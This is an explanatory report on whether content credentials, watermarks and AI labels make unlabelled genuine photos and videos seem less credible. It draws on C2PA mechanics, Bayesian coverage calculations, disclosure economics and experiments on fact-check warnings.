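# Do provenance labels and watermarks make unlabelled authentic media seem less credible?

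## Content credentials, watermarks and AI labels, and what a missing one can mean

Provenance is the record of where a media file came from and how it changed on its way to the viewer. Photographs and video online may now carry this information in several forms. Content credentials are signed provenance records in an open standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Watermarks are signals, usually invisible, in a file's pixels or sound. AI labels are visible notices that someone made or altered an item with AI. Much genuine footage has none of these, and as these markers become more common, viewers may begin to assume that such footage is fake.

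The worry is older than the current image generators. In 2019, the human rights group WITNESS published *Ticks or it didn't happen*, a report on authenticity marks ("ticks" are check marks in British English). The first dilemma it discusses is who a system of such marks would include and who it would shut out.

During the violence in Haiti in March 2024, BBC Verify, the broadcaster's checking team, examined a video of a gunfight in a cemetery and published it with a content credential. PetaPixel's *BBC Embraces Content Credentials to Verify Images* (2024) uses the video as its example of the BBC's new feature. Marcus's *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* (2024), written for the BBC, explains that its journalists check such material by comparing locations and weather and searching for other copies. When the images come from people without C2PA-enabled devices, the BBC signs these findings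 into its own version. The same scene could therefore reach a viewer with a credential from the BBC and without one from an ordinary account, because of the BBC's signing system rather than anything that happened in the cemetery.

### How a signed record reaches the screen

To create a content credential, a C2PA-enabled camera or an AI generator writes statements about the file it has just made. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls these statements assertions, and they can cover the time and place of capture, the device, the edits and any use of AI. The software also computes a hash, a short string that depends on the whole file and changes if even one pixel does. It combines the assertions and the hash into a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that stays with the device or program. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature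 came from that private key. The finished record is usually stored inside the file.

An app that reads credentials computes the hash of the image file it receives and checks that it matches the hash in the claim, which was computed when the image was signed. It also checks that the signature fits the claim and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. If all three checks pass, the app can show a badge, often a small pin with the letters "cr", which opens a panel with the file's history. If any check fails, the app can flag the record as invalid. A record can also be incomplete, for instance because someone cropped the picture in a program that does not write credentials.

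Editing programs that support the standard add a new signed record and keep the earlier one, so a news photograph can carry a history from the camera through the picture desk. Under C2PA's current rules, only hardware and software, not people, can sign the main record, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. A publisher can attach its name by adding a separate statement signed with a second certificate. A valid credential may therefore identify the camera but leave the photographer anonymous, which C2PA presents as a privacy protection.

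Apple took its own approach with Reference Image, a feature of the iPhone 18 Pro announced in September (Apple, 2026). *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) described how it works. Each camera sensor generates its own key on the factory line and never releases the private half. When the user chooses Reference mode, the camera restarts into a strict state in which the sensor leaves the pixels unaltered, without tone adjustment or compression. The sensor signs the raw data together with the earliest possible time of capture, and the phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure. If the user later requests it, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign the result. The user then has an ordinary photo that can be edited and a fixed reference that would still show, for example, a passer-by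 erased from the photo.

### Hidden signals and visible notices

An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in a picture or sound. A program called an encoder creates it by shifting the values of many pixels or audio samples by amounts too small for people to notice, and a matching detector can find it. The pattern may hold a few facts about origin, or only an identifying number that leads to a fuller record in a database. If an app strips the signed credential from a file, the number in the watermark can still lead to a stored copy of that credential.

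A good watermark survives cropping, colour changes and screenshots, any of which can easily remove a signed record. But detecting a watermark is less certain than checking a hash, because the detector makes a statistical judgement and can miss a watermark or report one that isn't there. Designers also have to keep the method secret, because anyone who knows it can work out how to remove the mark. As a result, each company's watermark generally needs that company's detector.

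The watermark that readers are most likely to meet is Google's SynthID. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories looked into supposed police bodycam footage of a kidnapped child's rescue at Orlando airport, and Google's Gemini verification tool found SynthID in both the picture and the sound (Thompson, 2026, *FAKE Bodycam Footage Shows Kidnapped Child Being Rescued At Orlando Airport*). In another case that month, the tool first identified a video of a woman on a Washington train as the work of Google's AI and then changed its finding, which Thompson attributed to a bug (Thompson, 2026, *'Before Patriot Front' Video Of Woman From Reuters Subway Photo*). Someone scrolling past either video could not have seen a watermark. Viewers learn of one only if somebody runs the detector and publishes the result, or if a platform does so automatically and displays a notice.

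*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) describes three main ways platforms decide where to put AI labels. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic content. Platforms usually label content made with their own AI tools. Several also add a label if an uploaded file's C2PA record mentions AI. Laws in some countries promote labelling too. Chinese rules, for instance, require conspicuous labels on AI content that could mislead the public.

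Generators can also stamp a logo on the picture. DW, the German broadcaster, checked two fake TikTok videos and found the logo of the Sora video generator on one, set in a university classroom, and TikTok's own AI notice on the other, which showed immigration agents at a soccer match. A logo is weak proof because anybody can add one to a real recording, as the Hong Kong fact-checking project Annie Lab (2025) noted about a video with the logo of Google's Veo generator. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, by Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), warns of "reversal" attacks, in which someone forges or manipulates a mark so that real media appears synthetic or synthetic media appears real.

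A content credential can describe any file, while watermarks and AI labels mostly mark AI-made media. *Frequently-asked questions*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the credential standard, says a credential can show that a picture came from a C2PA-enabled camera or that an AI tool generated it. The "cr" pin alone therefore does not distinguish a news photograph from a synthetic one, and the viewer has to open the panel. A missing AI label is what one would hope for on a bystander's real video, but a missing credential is different because the video could have had one.

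### Why a file arrives with no visible label

The reasons fall at different points along the path from the camera or generator to the viewer.

- The device did not support it. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a signing service for individual photographers, covers still images only as of December 2026, so a video from the same camera leaves without a record. Apple confines Reference Image to the main camera of its newest Pro phones. At launch it offered no capture in the EU and left the feature out altogether in China.
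- The user left it off or turned it off. Apple's Reference mode is opt-in, and C2PA treats its own records as optional. A bystander with a few seconds to film something may not think of changing a camera mode. Someone filming the police may have good reasons to want no record of when and where.
- An app or platform removed it. A screenshot makes a new file with no record, and many programs drop metadata (the descriptive data stored with a file) as a matter of routine. Some removal is deliberate. IPTC advises publishers to strip every existing record and sign afresh with only the details they are willing to stand behind, which protects sources.
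- The platform does not display it. In July 2026 apps and websites generally did not show credentials by default, and most people needed a browser extension to see the pin. LinkedIn does show it, but strips the record from the image it displays, so anybody who saves and reposts that image passes on an unlabelled copy.
- The generator never added it. People can run AI generators on their own computers, where, as Young and colleagues point out, marking methods are hard to secure and easy to hack. The uploader may then simply say nothing about AI. Someone can also scrub off a mark that the generator did add: beginners can remove visible logos, and skilled attackers can defeat even strong watermarks.

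In all of these cases, the viewer sees no label. A real clip from a five-year-old phone and a synthetic one from a home computer both arrive without one, and the viewer can't tell why it is missing.

### Authentic, true and from a trustworthy source

Even a label that stays attached when a file is shared covers less than many viewers assume. Authenticity, meaning whether a recording shows something that happened, is separate from whether the caption is true. A genuine photograph of a flood in 2015 is still genuine when somebody posts it as last night's flood, and an AI-made drawing of a new bridge can accompany an accurate report that the bridge has opened. Whether the person or organisation behind the post deserves trust is also a separate question, since careful newsrooms make mistakes and unreliable accounts sometimes post real footage.

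Content credentials mainly describe a file's history. C2PA states that provenance information alone cannot establish that content is "true, accurate or factual", and Young and colleagues add that the value of a validated record depends on how much the viewer trusts whoever signed it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues observe a similar limit in AI labels, which disclose that AI made an image but not whether the image misleads anyone.

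A signature can reveal changes made to a file after signing, but not earlier ones. The Haitian video was an example. On 28 March, BBC News added a correction to *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*. Some of the gunfire on the soundtrack had come from an older, unrelated video, and a social media user had edited it in before the BBC published the clip. The BBC muted that passage and rewrote its commentary. The credential could have been technically sound and the broadcaster sincere, yet viewers still heard gunfire that had not happened in that cemetery. Cameras have a similar problem because they can validly sign a photograph of a screen. Sony tries to address this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional.

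Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, distinguish the credibility of a provenance record from the credibility of the media it describes, and warn that people confuse the two. They also distinguish trust, which is how reliable an item's information seems, from perceived accuracy, which is agreement with the claim attached to it. The wording of questions in this research matters because a person who answers "no" to "Is this headline accurate?" may well believe that the photograph above it is real.

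### How labels on some items change belief in others

A label can change how people judge the unlabelled items around it. The oldest idea of this sort is the implied truth effect, from research on fact-checking, in which warnings on some false claims make the unmarked ones seem more accurate. If fact-checkers flag only one of two false headlines in a feed, a reader may assume that somebody checked the other and found nothing wrong with it.

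The implied authenticity effect is the same reasoning applied to pictures. If several images in a feed have AI labels, an unlabelled image seems more likely to be a photograph. This makes a bystander's real photograph more believable, but also a forger's generated picture of a flooded airport if it has no label.

Credentials on genuine media may instead produce the implied falsity effect, in which unlabelled real media seem less credible because other media carry credentials or labels. A viewer who has seen the BBC's signed copy of the cemetery video may decide that another bystander's recording with no badge is fake. The organisations behind the standard differ on this outcome. C2PA says it does not intend to create a "two-tier media ecosystem". IPTC expects audiences to grow suspicious of content without provenance, and hopes that a missing record will in future be enough to suggest that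 content might not be trustworthy. Young and colleagues, by contrast, want more research on how to display provenance and better media literacy, so that people do not discredit legitimate media for lacking a record.

General scepticism is a fall in belief in all media, true and false, after people hear warnings about fakes. It can occur even when no media are marked. A voter who has just watched a public notice about deepfakes, for example, may doubt a genuine recording of a candidate as much as a forged one. Implied falsity would lower belief in the genuine recording only if other recordings had credentials or labels. To tell the two effects apart, a researcher needs to know how people judge the same real clip when nothing is labelled, and how they judge it after a general warning alone.

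## What a missing label should tell a careful viewer

How much a missing label should count against a clip depends on coverage, the share of a class of media that reaches viewers with a visible label. A viewer who knew how often real media arrive with a credential, how often AI-made media arrive with an AI label, and roughly how much of the feed is real could estimate the chance that an unlabelled clip is real.

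### Counting the unlabelled files

Suppose a feed has 1,000 images and videos, of which 800 are real and 200 are AI-made, so the real share, r, is 0.8. Let a be the share of real media shown with a credential that traces them to a camera, and w the share of AI-made media shown with an AI label. Assume for now that no label is false, so no real file has an AI label and no AI-made file has a camera's credential.

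Suppose that 200 of 1,000 files are AI-made and 800 are real. If 30% of the AI-made files have a label and 5% of the real files have a credential, 140 AI-made files and 760 real files have neither. The chance that an unlabelled file is real is therefore 760 in 900, or about 84%, which is slightly more than the 80% the viewer would have assumed before looking for a label.

Written generally, this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in:

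P(real | no label) = r(1 − a) / (r(1 − a) + (1 − r)(1 − w))

The chance that an unlabelled item in the feed is real is the share of the feed that is real and unlabelled, divided by the share that is unlabelled for any reason.

The effect of a missing label is easier to see in odds. Before a viewer looks for a label, the odds that a file is real are r to (1 − r), here 4 to 1. Finding no label multiplies those odds by (1 − a)/(1 − w). If a equals w, the multiplier is 1 and the missing label gives the viewer no information. A missing label makes a file less likely to be real only when a is larger than w. With r at 0.8 and w at 0.3, the results are as follows.

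| Share of real media with a credential (a) | Unlabelled real files | Unlabelled AI-made files | Odds of "real" multiplied by | Chance an unlabelled file is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 760 | 140 | 1.36 | 84% |
| 0.30 | 560 | 140 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 320 | 140 | 0.57 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 140 | 0.07 | 22% |

Even when 60% of real media have credentials, an unlabelled file in this feed is still more likely to be real than not. The chance falls to 50% only when 82.5% of real media have them. It also depends heavily on the starting mix. If half the feed were AI-made, the chance would already be down to 36% with credentials on 60% of real media.

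The formula also separates three effects that are easy to confuse. The implied authenticity effect comes from w. If platforms label 30% of AI-made files and no real file has a credential, belief that an unlabelled file is real rises from 80% to 85%. The implied falsity effect comes from a. If 30% of real files have credentials and platforms label no AI-made files, that belief falls from 80% to 74%. General scepticism lowers r. If a deepfake warning leads a viewer to think only 60% of the feed is real, their belief in an unlabelled clip in the first row of the table falls from 84% to 67%, even though no labels have changed.

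The last row is less alarming than it looks, because 760 of the 800 real files in that feed have a credential. A viewer who accepted only files with a credential would be right about 960 files out of 1,000. In the first row, a viewer relying on labels alone does best by accepting the unlabelled files, and would be right about 860. Careful viewers therefore make fewer mistakes as credentials become nearly universal, but their mistakes change from believing fakes (all 140 errors in the first row) to rejecting real files (all 40 in the last row).

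A viewer need not keep rejecting those 40 files, because other evidence can change the odds. Suppose a journalist matches the buildings in an unlabelled clip to satellite pictures, and such a match is ten times as likely for a real clip as for a fake one. If that evidence is independent of the label, the odds in the last row rise from 0.29:1 to 2.9:1, a probability of about 74% that the clip is real. WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) similarly treats provenance as one marker of authenticity alongside fact-checking, forensic analysis and personal experience, and argues that people should not automatically discredit content that lacks it.

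### Coverage differs from source to source

The value of a differs greatly among the people who make real media. Credentials can be lost at every step between the device and the viewer, and the losses multiply. If 60% of real files came from suitable devices, half of the owners used the feature and a third of the records ended up as a visible badge, a would be only about 0.1. A newspaper that signs every photograph might have an a close to 1 on its own website but close to 0 for screenshots of that website in a group chat, because a screenshot doesn't keep the record.

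So a careful viewer would use the value of a that fits the source and the route. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of a broadcaster's pictures are real and that 90% of the real ones appear on its site with a credential. Suppose also that 80% of a stranger's phone videos are real and that 2% of the real ones have a credential. In both cases, w stays at 0.3.

A missing credential lowers the odds that the broadcaster's picture is authentic from 49:1 to 7:1, so belief falls from 98% to about 88%. It slightly raises the odds for the stranger's video, from 4:1 to 5.6:1, so belief rises from 80% to 85%. The missing credential is much stronger evidence in the broadcaster's case, but the two items end up almost equally believable because the broadcaster had a far better record.

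A viewer who uses one value of a for every source will misjudge some of them. If two-thirds of the real items in a feed come from broadcasters like this one and a third from strangers, the average a is about 0.6. Using that average, the viewer would put the probability that the stranger's video is real at 70% instead of 85%. The stranger loses credibility only because other people signed their work. The evidence does not justify this implied falsity effect, whereas suspicion of an unsigned picture on the broadcaster's own site is justified.

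*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) suggests introducing credentials where they are most useful, with priority for official announcements, high-reach news, election information and court evidence, and accepts that the rest of the internet will remain unauthenticated. Under that policy, a missing credential would be a strong reason to doubt a video said to come from an election office, but very little reason to doubt one from a passer-by. Viewers would need to distinguish the two cases to judge either video correctly.

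For some real footage, a will always be zero. WITNESS mentions the huge stock of media made before these systems existed. It also worries that people who criticise those in power would have to choose between visibility and safety if platforms demanded provenance details that could endanger them. When a is zero, a missing credential is never evidence against an item, however common credentials become on new footage from other people.

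### The model behind the implied truth effect

Research on false news used the same kind of reasoning before anyone applied it to credentials. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) presents a Bayesian model of someone reading headlines, some of which have a warning from fact-checkers. The reader starts with beliefs about whether a headline is true, how likely it is that fact-checkers looked at it, and how likely they are to have made a mistake. The reader then revises the first belief depending on whether there is a warning. In the model, a warning always lowers belief in the headline and the lack of one always raises it, whatever values the reader starts from.

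A simplified model shows why a headline without a warning becomes more believable, as long as fact-checkers are right more often than wrong. Let c be the chance that fact-checkers examined the headline and e the chance that they judged it wrongly if they did. A true headline gets a warning only if they examined it and judged it wrongly, so its chance of having no warning is 1 − ce. A false headline gets a warning only if they examined it and judged it correctly, so its chance of having no warning is 1 − c(1 − e), which is smaller when e is below one half. If c is 0.4 and e is 0.05, the two chances are 0.98 and 0.62, and a reader who thought the headline was 50% likely to be true should raise that to 61%.

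In a second version of the model, fact-checkers also put a "verified" tag on headlines they find to be true, and the implied truth effect falls to zero. In the simplified version, this happens because every headline they check gets a tag. True and false headlines are therefore equally likely to go untagged, with probability 1 − c, and a missing tag means only that nobody has checked the headline.

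If fact-checkers make no mistakes, both versions of the headline model are special cases of the formula for media. Warnings alone correspond to a = 0, where unlabelled items can only gain credibility. Warnings and verification together correspond to a = w, where the credibility of unlabelled items doesn't change. The headline model doesn't cover the case where a is larger than w, in which unlabelled items lose credibility. In that model, one group of fact-checkers assigns both tags, and the simplified version assumes they check true and false headlines equally often. For media, a photographer or camera maker decides whether to attach credentials, while a generator's developer, an uploader or a platform decides whether to attach an AI label, so nothing keeps a and w equal.

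The headline model also concerns claims rather than pictures. But its central assumption about readers has some support. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, 21.5% of the participants asked thought that fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines.

### When the sender decides whether to show proof

Fact-checkers tag other people's headlines, but photographers usually choose whether to certify their own pictures. Economists study such choices as verifiable disclosure, in which a sender may prove a fact or stay silent but cannot lie about it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how an audience can infer bad news from a sender's silence.

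Suppose sellers have goods of quality 1 to 5, with each grade equally common, and buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If nobody proves their quality, buyers expect the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by proving theirs. Buyers then infer that the silent sellers have a 1, 2 or 3, and expect 2, so sellers with a 3 gain by proving it. That lowers the expected quality of the silent group to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 prove theirs too. Only sellers with a 1 are left, and buyers assume that any silent seller has the lowest quality. Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on proof costing sellers little, on every seller having it, and on buyers knowing both of these things.

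Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, expect something similar with political recordings. Their formula is nearly the same as the one for unlabelled media, but with a fake detector in place of the AI label. In one of their examples, 30% of the recordings in circulation are synthetic, and the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. If no recordings have credentials, one that passes the detector has a 96% chance of being real. If 90% of real recordings have a credential, one that passes the detector without a credential has only a 69% chance of being real. That chance falls to about 42% with a weaker detector that catches 70% of the fakes.

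They consider this drop to be how provenance works rather than a defect, because it puts unsigned recordings at a disadvantage. They expect campaigns to sign every recording they want people to believe, leaving unsigned only those that nobody vouches for. This is the same reasoning as in the sellers' market, and it seems plausible for a political campaign that has staff and can buy new cameras. It is much less plausible for a bystander, who may have had no way to sign anything.

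The economists Ronald Dye, in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon, in 1988, addressed this complication by studying company managers who may or may not have information to disclose, while investors cannot tell which. A manager with bad news can then hide among those who have no news, so investors can no longer treat every silence as the worst case. In the sellers' market, suppose half of the sellers cannot prove their quality. Buyers then expect about 2.6 from a silent seller, and sellers who could prove a 1 or a 2 prefer to keep quiet. If only one seller in ten lacks proof, buyers expect about 1.7. If nine in ten lack it, they expect about 2.9, so silence barely counts against a seller. Jung and Kwon showed that silence looks worse as investors become surer that the manager has information.

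The owner of an old phone that cannot sign footage is like a seller without proof, and a forger benefits from being hard to tell apart from that person. Leaving footage unlabelled is therefore safest for forgers now, while few people can sign theirs. As more people gain the means to sign, it would become riskier for forgers and also for the honest bystanders who still could not sign, though there would be fewer of them.

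Makers of AI content have the opposite incentive, because an AI label usually hurts them. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models creators deciding whether to disclose that they used AI. Viewers value content with an AI label at a fraction f of its quality. If the creator doesn't disclose the AI use and the platform detects it, viewers reduce the value by a further factor k, because they take the omission for concealment.

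Suppose f is 0.6 and k is 0.5 for every viewer. A creator who discloses keeps 60% of the content's value, while one who says nothing keeps 100% if the platform misses it and 30% if the platform detects it. Other things being equal, creators do better by saying nothing whenever the chance of detection is below about 57%. The value of w therefore depends partly on how viewers treat labelled content and how good the platform's detection is.

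Where labelling is voluntary, makers of real media have a reason to attach credentials and makers of synthetic media have a reason to avoid labels. Both tendencies make an unlabelled item seem less credible. Generators that add marks automatically and laws that require labels raise w again.

### How people read silence in the laboratory

The theory assumes that people draw the right conclusion when someone withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to another player, the receiver, or show nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Players earned cash based on their own decisions, other players' decisions and chance. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher the guess was,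 so a sender with a low number had a reason to hide it.

The game is a simplified version of the sellers' market in which every sender could prove their number. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should show it, and a receiver who sees no number should guess 1.

Senders showed the high numbers, but they held back more of the lower ones than the theory predicts. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, both in their guesses and in the beliefs they reported. Senders were right, on average, about how receivers would guess, and how much they held back depended strongly on those expectations. A sender with a 2 should show it to a receiver who would otherwise guess 1.5, but hide it from one who would guess 2.5. Hiding low numbers therefore benefits senders as long as enough receivers guess too high.

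The players were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. News readers are mostly in the same situation, since they seldom learn whether an unlabelled clip was real. If they behave like the players, they will react too weakly to a missing credential, and the implied falsity effect will be smaller than the formula gives. But the players knew that every sender could have shown the number, while a viewer has to guess whether the person filming could have attached a credential. A viewer who wrongly assumes that everybody can attach one may be too sceptical, even if the same person would be too trusting in the game.

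Two related experiments suggest that this lack of scepticism varies. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. Senders expected receivers to become more suspicious of whatever was left out, particularly if only one attribute was disclosed, but receivers did not. A credential can also be selective, for example by listing the device and the edits but not the place. On this evidence, viewers may not wonder about the omission, which would help both forgers and photographers protecting a source.

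Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, varied whether the hidden information concerned the receiver personally. Receivers were significantly less sceptical about silence if the sceptical conclusion threatened their self-image, and no more sceptical than usual if it flattered them. The experiment tested threats to self-image, not to political loyalty, so it would be a guess to predict that people will overlook a missing credential on footage that embarrasses the other political side.

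### False labels, inattention and wrong beliefs about coverage

The formula assumed that no label is false, but labels can be false. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specifications let software detect changes only to certain parts of the file. Young and colleagues add that a valid record can contain arbitrary statements, which someone may have signed at the start or added later by signing the file again.

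Suppose that 2% of real files in the feed of 1,000 wrongly have an AI label and that forgers put a camera's credential on 2% of AI-made files, with a still at 0.05 and w at 0.3. The chance that an unlabelled file is real barely changes, staying close to 85%. But 16 of the 76 files with an AI label are real, or about one in five, and 4 of the 44 files with a credential are fake. Small error rates therefore mostly affect the labelled files, especially real footage wrongly marked as AI, because real files outnumber fakes.

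The formula also treats a credential as either present or absent, but software may show one that is incomplete or invalid. Feng and colleagues found that participants trusted an authentic news image significantly less if its provenance record was marked invalid than if the record was normal. If a real photograph has been edited in an unsupported program, viewers could trust it less with a broken record than with no record at all.

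Inattention, by contrast, should make a missing label less informative, because viewers who overlook labels will see many labelled files as unlabelled. If a viewer notices only a quarter of all labels and allows for this, an apparently unlabelled file in a feed with a at 0.6 and w at 0.3 has a 79% chance of being real, compared with 70% for a viewer who notices every label.

Darapaneni and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own model, that voters mostly do not update their beliefs this way. If so, they argue, people do more harm by feeling free to disbelieve genuine recordings than by believing fakes. A politician caught on tape can then deny the recording, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. The politician's existing supporters would accept the denial without any calculation about coverage.

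Finally, viewers have to guess a and w. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the coverage of credentials as low in 2026, but someone who has read several announcements about new cameras and the "cr" pin might think it is high. If a is really 0.05 and this viewer believes it is 0.6, they will give an unlabelled clip a 70% chance of being authentic, when the correct figure is 84%. Viewers can also be too trusting. Someone who thinks that platforms label 90% of AI-made files, when they label only 30%, would give the same clip a 97% chance, and would be just as confident about every unlabelled fake.

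## Experiments with warnings about false news

Researchers tested how people interpret the absence of a warning on news headlines before anyone tested how they interpret the absence of provenance credentials. The warnings in these experiments come from fact-checkers and concern the truth of a claim rather than the origin of a picture. But participants face much the same problem as someone looking at unlabelled footage, because only some items are marked and it is often unclear why.

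### Warnings on some of the false headlines

Pennycook and colleagues ran two experiments to test their model's prediction that warnings on some headlines make the rest more believable. They recruited 5,271 Americans for the first in July and August 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant saw 24 headlines laid out as Facebook posts with pictures, 12 true and 12 false, and rated the accuracy of each on a four-point scale. A control group saw no warnings. The other participants saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time, on six of the 12 false headlines.

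With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored 0.220 in the control group and 0.187 when they were tagged. In the group that saw tags, untagged false headlines scored 0.229, and true headlines scored 0.542, compared with 0.530 in the control group. The gain for untagged headlines was about a third the size of the loss for tagged ones, and was similar for true and false headlines. Both effects were small, perhaps because the tag was easy to miss. Some participants' written answers suggested that they had not noticed the tag or had not understood it.

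Even a small increase in belief can matter if it applies to many headlines. If a tag lowers belief in one false headline by three times as much as it raises belief in each untagged one, warnings reduce average belief in false headlines only when fact-checkers tag more than a quarter of them. Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at a third. They doubt that fact-checkers could keep up, since false stories are much easier to write than to debunk. A leaked Facebook email from 2017 also indicated that the company took more than three days to add a tag after fact-checkers had disputed a story.

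Their second experiment, in 2019, used a much bolder mark and asked about sharing instead of accuracy. The 1,568 participants all had social media accounts and were willing to share political content. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and said whether they would consider sharing each one on Facebook. The instructions said that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and explained what a stamp or its absence meant.

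One group saw no stamps. Another saw the word "FALSE" in red across the picture on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group saw those stamps and "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The table gives the share of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
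| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | n/a | n/a | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, willingness to share stamped false headlines fell by almost half, but participants were more willing to share unstamped false headlines than when there were no stamps. Willingness to share unstamped true headlines also rose, but by less. The participants' explanations fit the model. In this group, 38.3% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, and another 6.3% wrote that the headlines could have been either verified or unchecked.

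Readers had some reason to draw this conclusion, since 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines they saw were true. But the other four were false, and the missing stamp helped them even more than it helped the true ones.

### When true stories have a mark too

The group that saw both stamps is the closest early analogue to credentials, because some genuine items had a mark in their favour and others did not. Participants in this group would share 35.2% of unstamped true headlines, compared with 40.9% when there were no stamps. (The article also gives the second figure as 40.1%, which would make the drop 4.9 points instead of 5.7.) The 35.2% was also 9.3 points lower than in the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps. Sharing of unstamped false headlines fell too, from 29.8% to 26.9%, and there was no clear evidence that the drop differed between true and false headlines.

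This loss is larger than careful reasoning would justify. Snopes had stamped 75% of the true headlines and 75% of the false ones, so a missing stamp was no evidence either way, and the model predicted that the implied truth effect would disappear but not reverse. Most participants seem to have understood the system, since only 16.0% still thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, but participants were still less willing to share those headlines.

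Pennycook and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that sharing depends on more than perceived accuracy. Someone who worries about looking gullible may prefer to share a story stamped "TRUE" over an unstamped one, even while thinking both are probably true. If so, the experiment shows that people are less willing to share unmarked stories, but not necessarily that they believe them less. That reluctance would still hurt a bystander who relies on strangers to spread a video.

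With both stamps in use, average willingness to share a true headline was 43.3%, slightly higher than without stamps, because 12 of the 16 true headlines gained about five points and the four that nobody had checked lost about six. Average willingness to share a false headline fell from 29.8% with no stamps to 21.1% with "FALSE" stamps, and to 17.0% with both. A platform judging by these averages would use both stamps, even though they made people less willing to share true stories that nobody had checked.

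The averages depend on 75% of true stories having a stamp. If the gain and the loss stayed the same size at other percentages, the average effect on true stories would be negative once fewer than about half of them had a stamp. But the loss would probably shrink, because a missing stamp should matter less when few stories have one. Pennycook and colleagues tested only one percentage, so their experiment cannot show how fast the loss would shrink.

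The analogy with credentials is also limited because, unlike a content credential, a "TRUE" stamp means that a claim has been judged true. If viewers understand what a credential means, it should raise the credibility of labelled items less than a "TRUE" stamp does, and reduce the credibility of unlabelled items less.

### Tests that found little or no implied truth effect

Clayton, Blair and colleagues, in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), looked for the same side effect and did not detect it. In May 2017 they recruited 2,994 people, also through Mechanical Turk, and showed most of them nine political headlines, six false and three true. Depending on the group, four of the six false headlines were tagged "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact", tagged "Rated false" by the same two sites, or left untagged.

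The tags reduced belief in the false headlines that had them. Participants rated false headlines as somewhat or very accurate 29% of the time without a tag, 19% with a "Disputed" tag, and 16% with a "Rated false" tag.

Clayton and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of tagging some headlines on belief in the untagged ones from zero. On a four-point scale, belief in untagged false headlines was 0.02 higher when other headlines were tagged "Disputed" and 0.04 higher when others were tagged "Rated false". Belief in untagged true headlines was 0.06 and 0.03 higher, respectively.

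These results do not contradict the earlier ones. Pennycook and colleagues measured a gain of about 0.03 on a four-point scale in their accuracy experiment. For the "Disputed" tag, Clayton and colleagues' data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.11, which includes no effect, a gain of 0.03, and a gain three times as large. Clayton and colleagues say their study was not precise enough to detect an effect as small as the one Pennycook and colleagues found.

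A platform has to weigh this side effect against the benefit of the warnings. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) reviewed the research and concluded that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread, and that they generally work across party lines. How much they help depends on the label's design and the content. A later paper by Martel and Rand, *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, in which a high proportion of the false posts had labels.

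If most false posts have a label, readers are right to believe an unlabelled one more readily. On a platform where fact-checkers label only a few false posts, a missing label is much weaker evidence that a post is true, but many more false posts gain credibility if readers rely on it. The experiments labelled between half and three-quarters of the false headlines, so they provide little evidence about such platforms.

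There is less evidence from real platforms. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe a study of Twitter's warning labels by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman, who found that labels overall did not change how people interacted with posts, although well-explained warnings could reduce interaction. If a label has little effect on its own post, its effect on the posts around it, if any, is probably even smaller. The implied truth effect is therefore probably real but small with a discreet tag, and reaches several percentage points with a red stamp whose meaning participants have just read.

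### General warnings and belief in true items

Platforms, governments and news programmes also warn people about false news in general, without saying which items to doubt.

Clayton and colleagues tested this in the same experiment by showing some participants a message before they saw any headlines. The message, modelled on one Facebook had shown its users, warned about misleading articles and gave tips for spotting them. It lowered belief in untagged false headlines by 0.08 on the four-point scale and belief in true headlines by 0.12. Both effects were small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. The drop for true headlines looks larger, but the data were not sufficient to establish a difference between the two.

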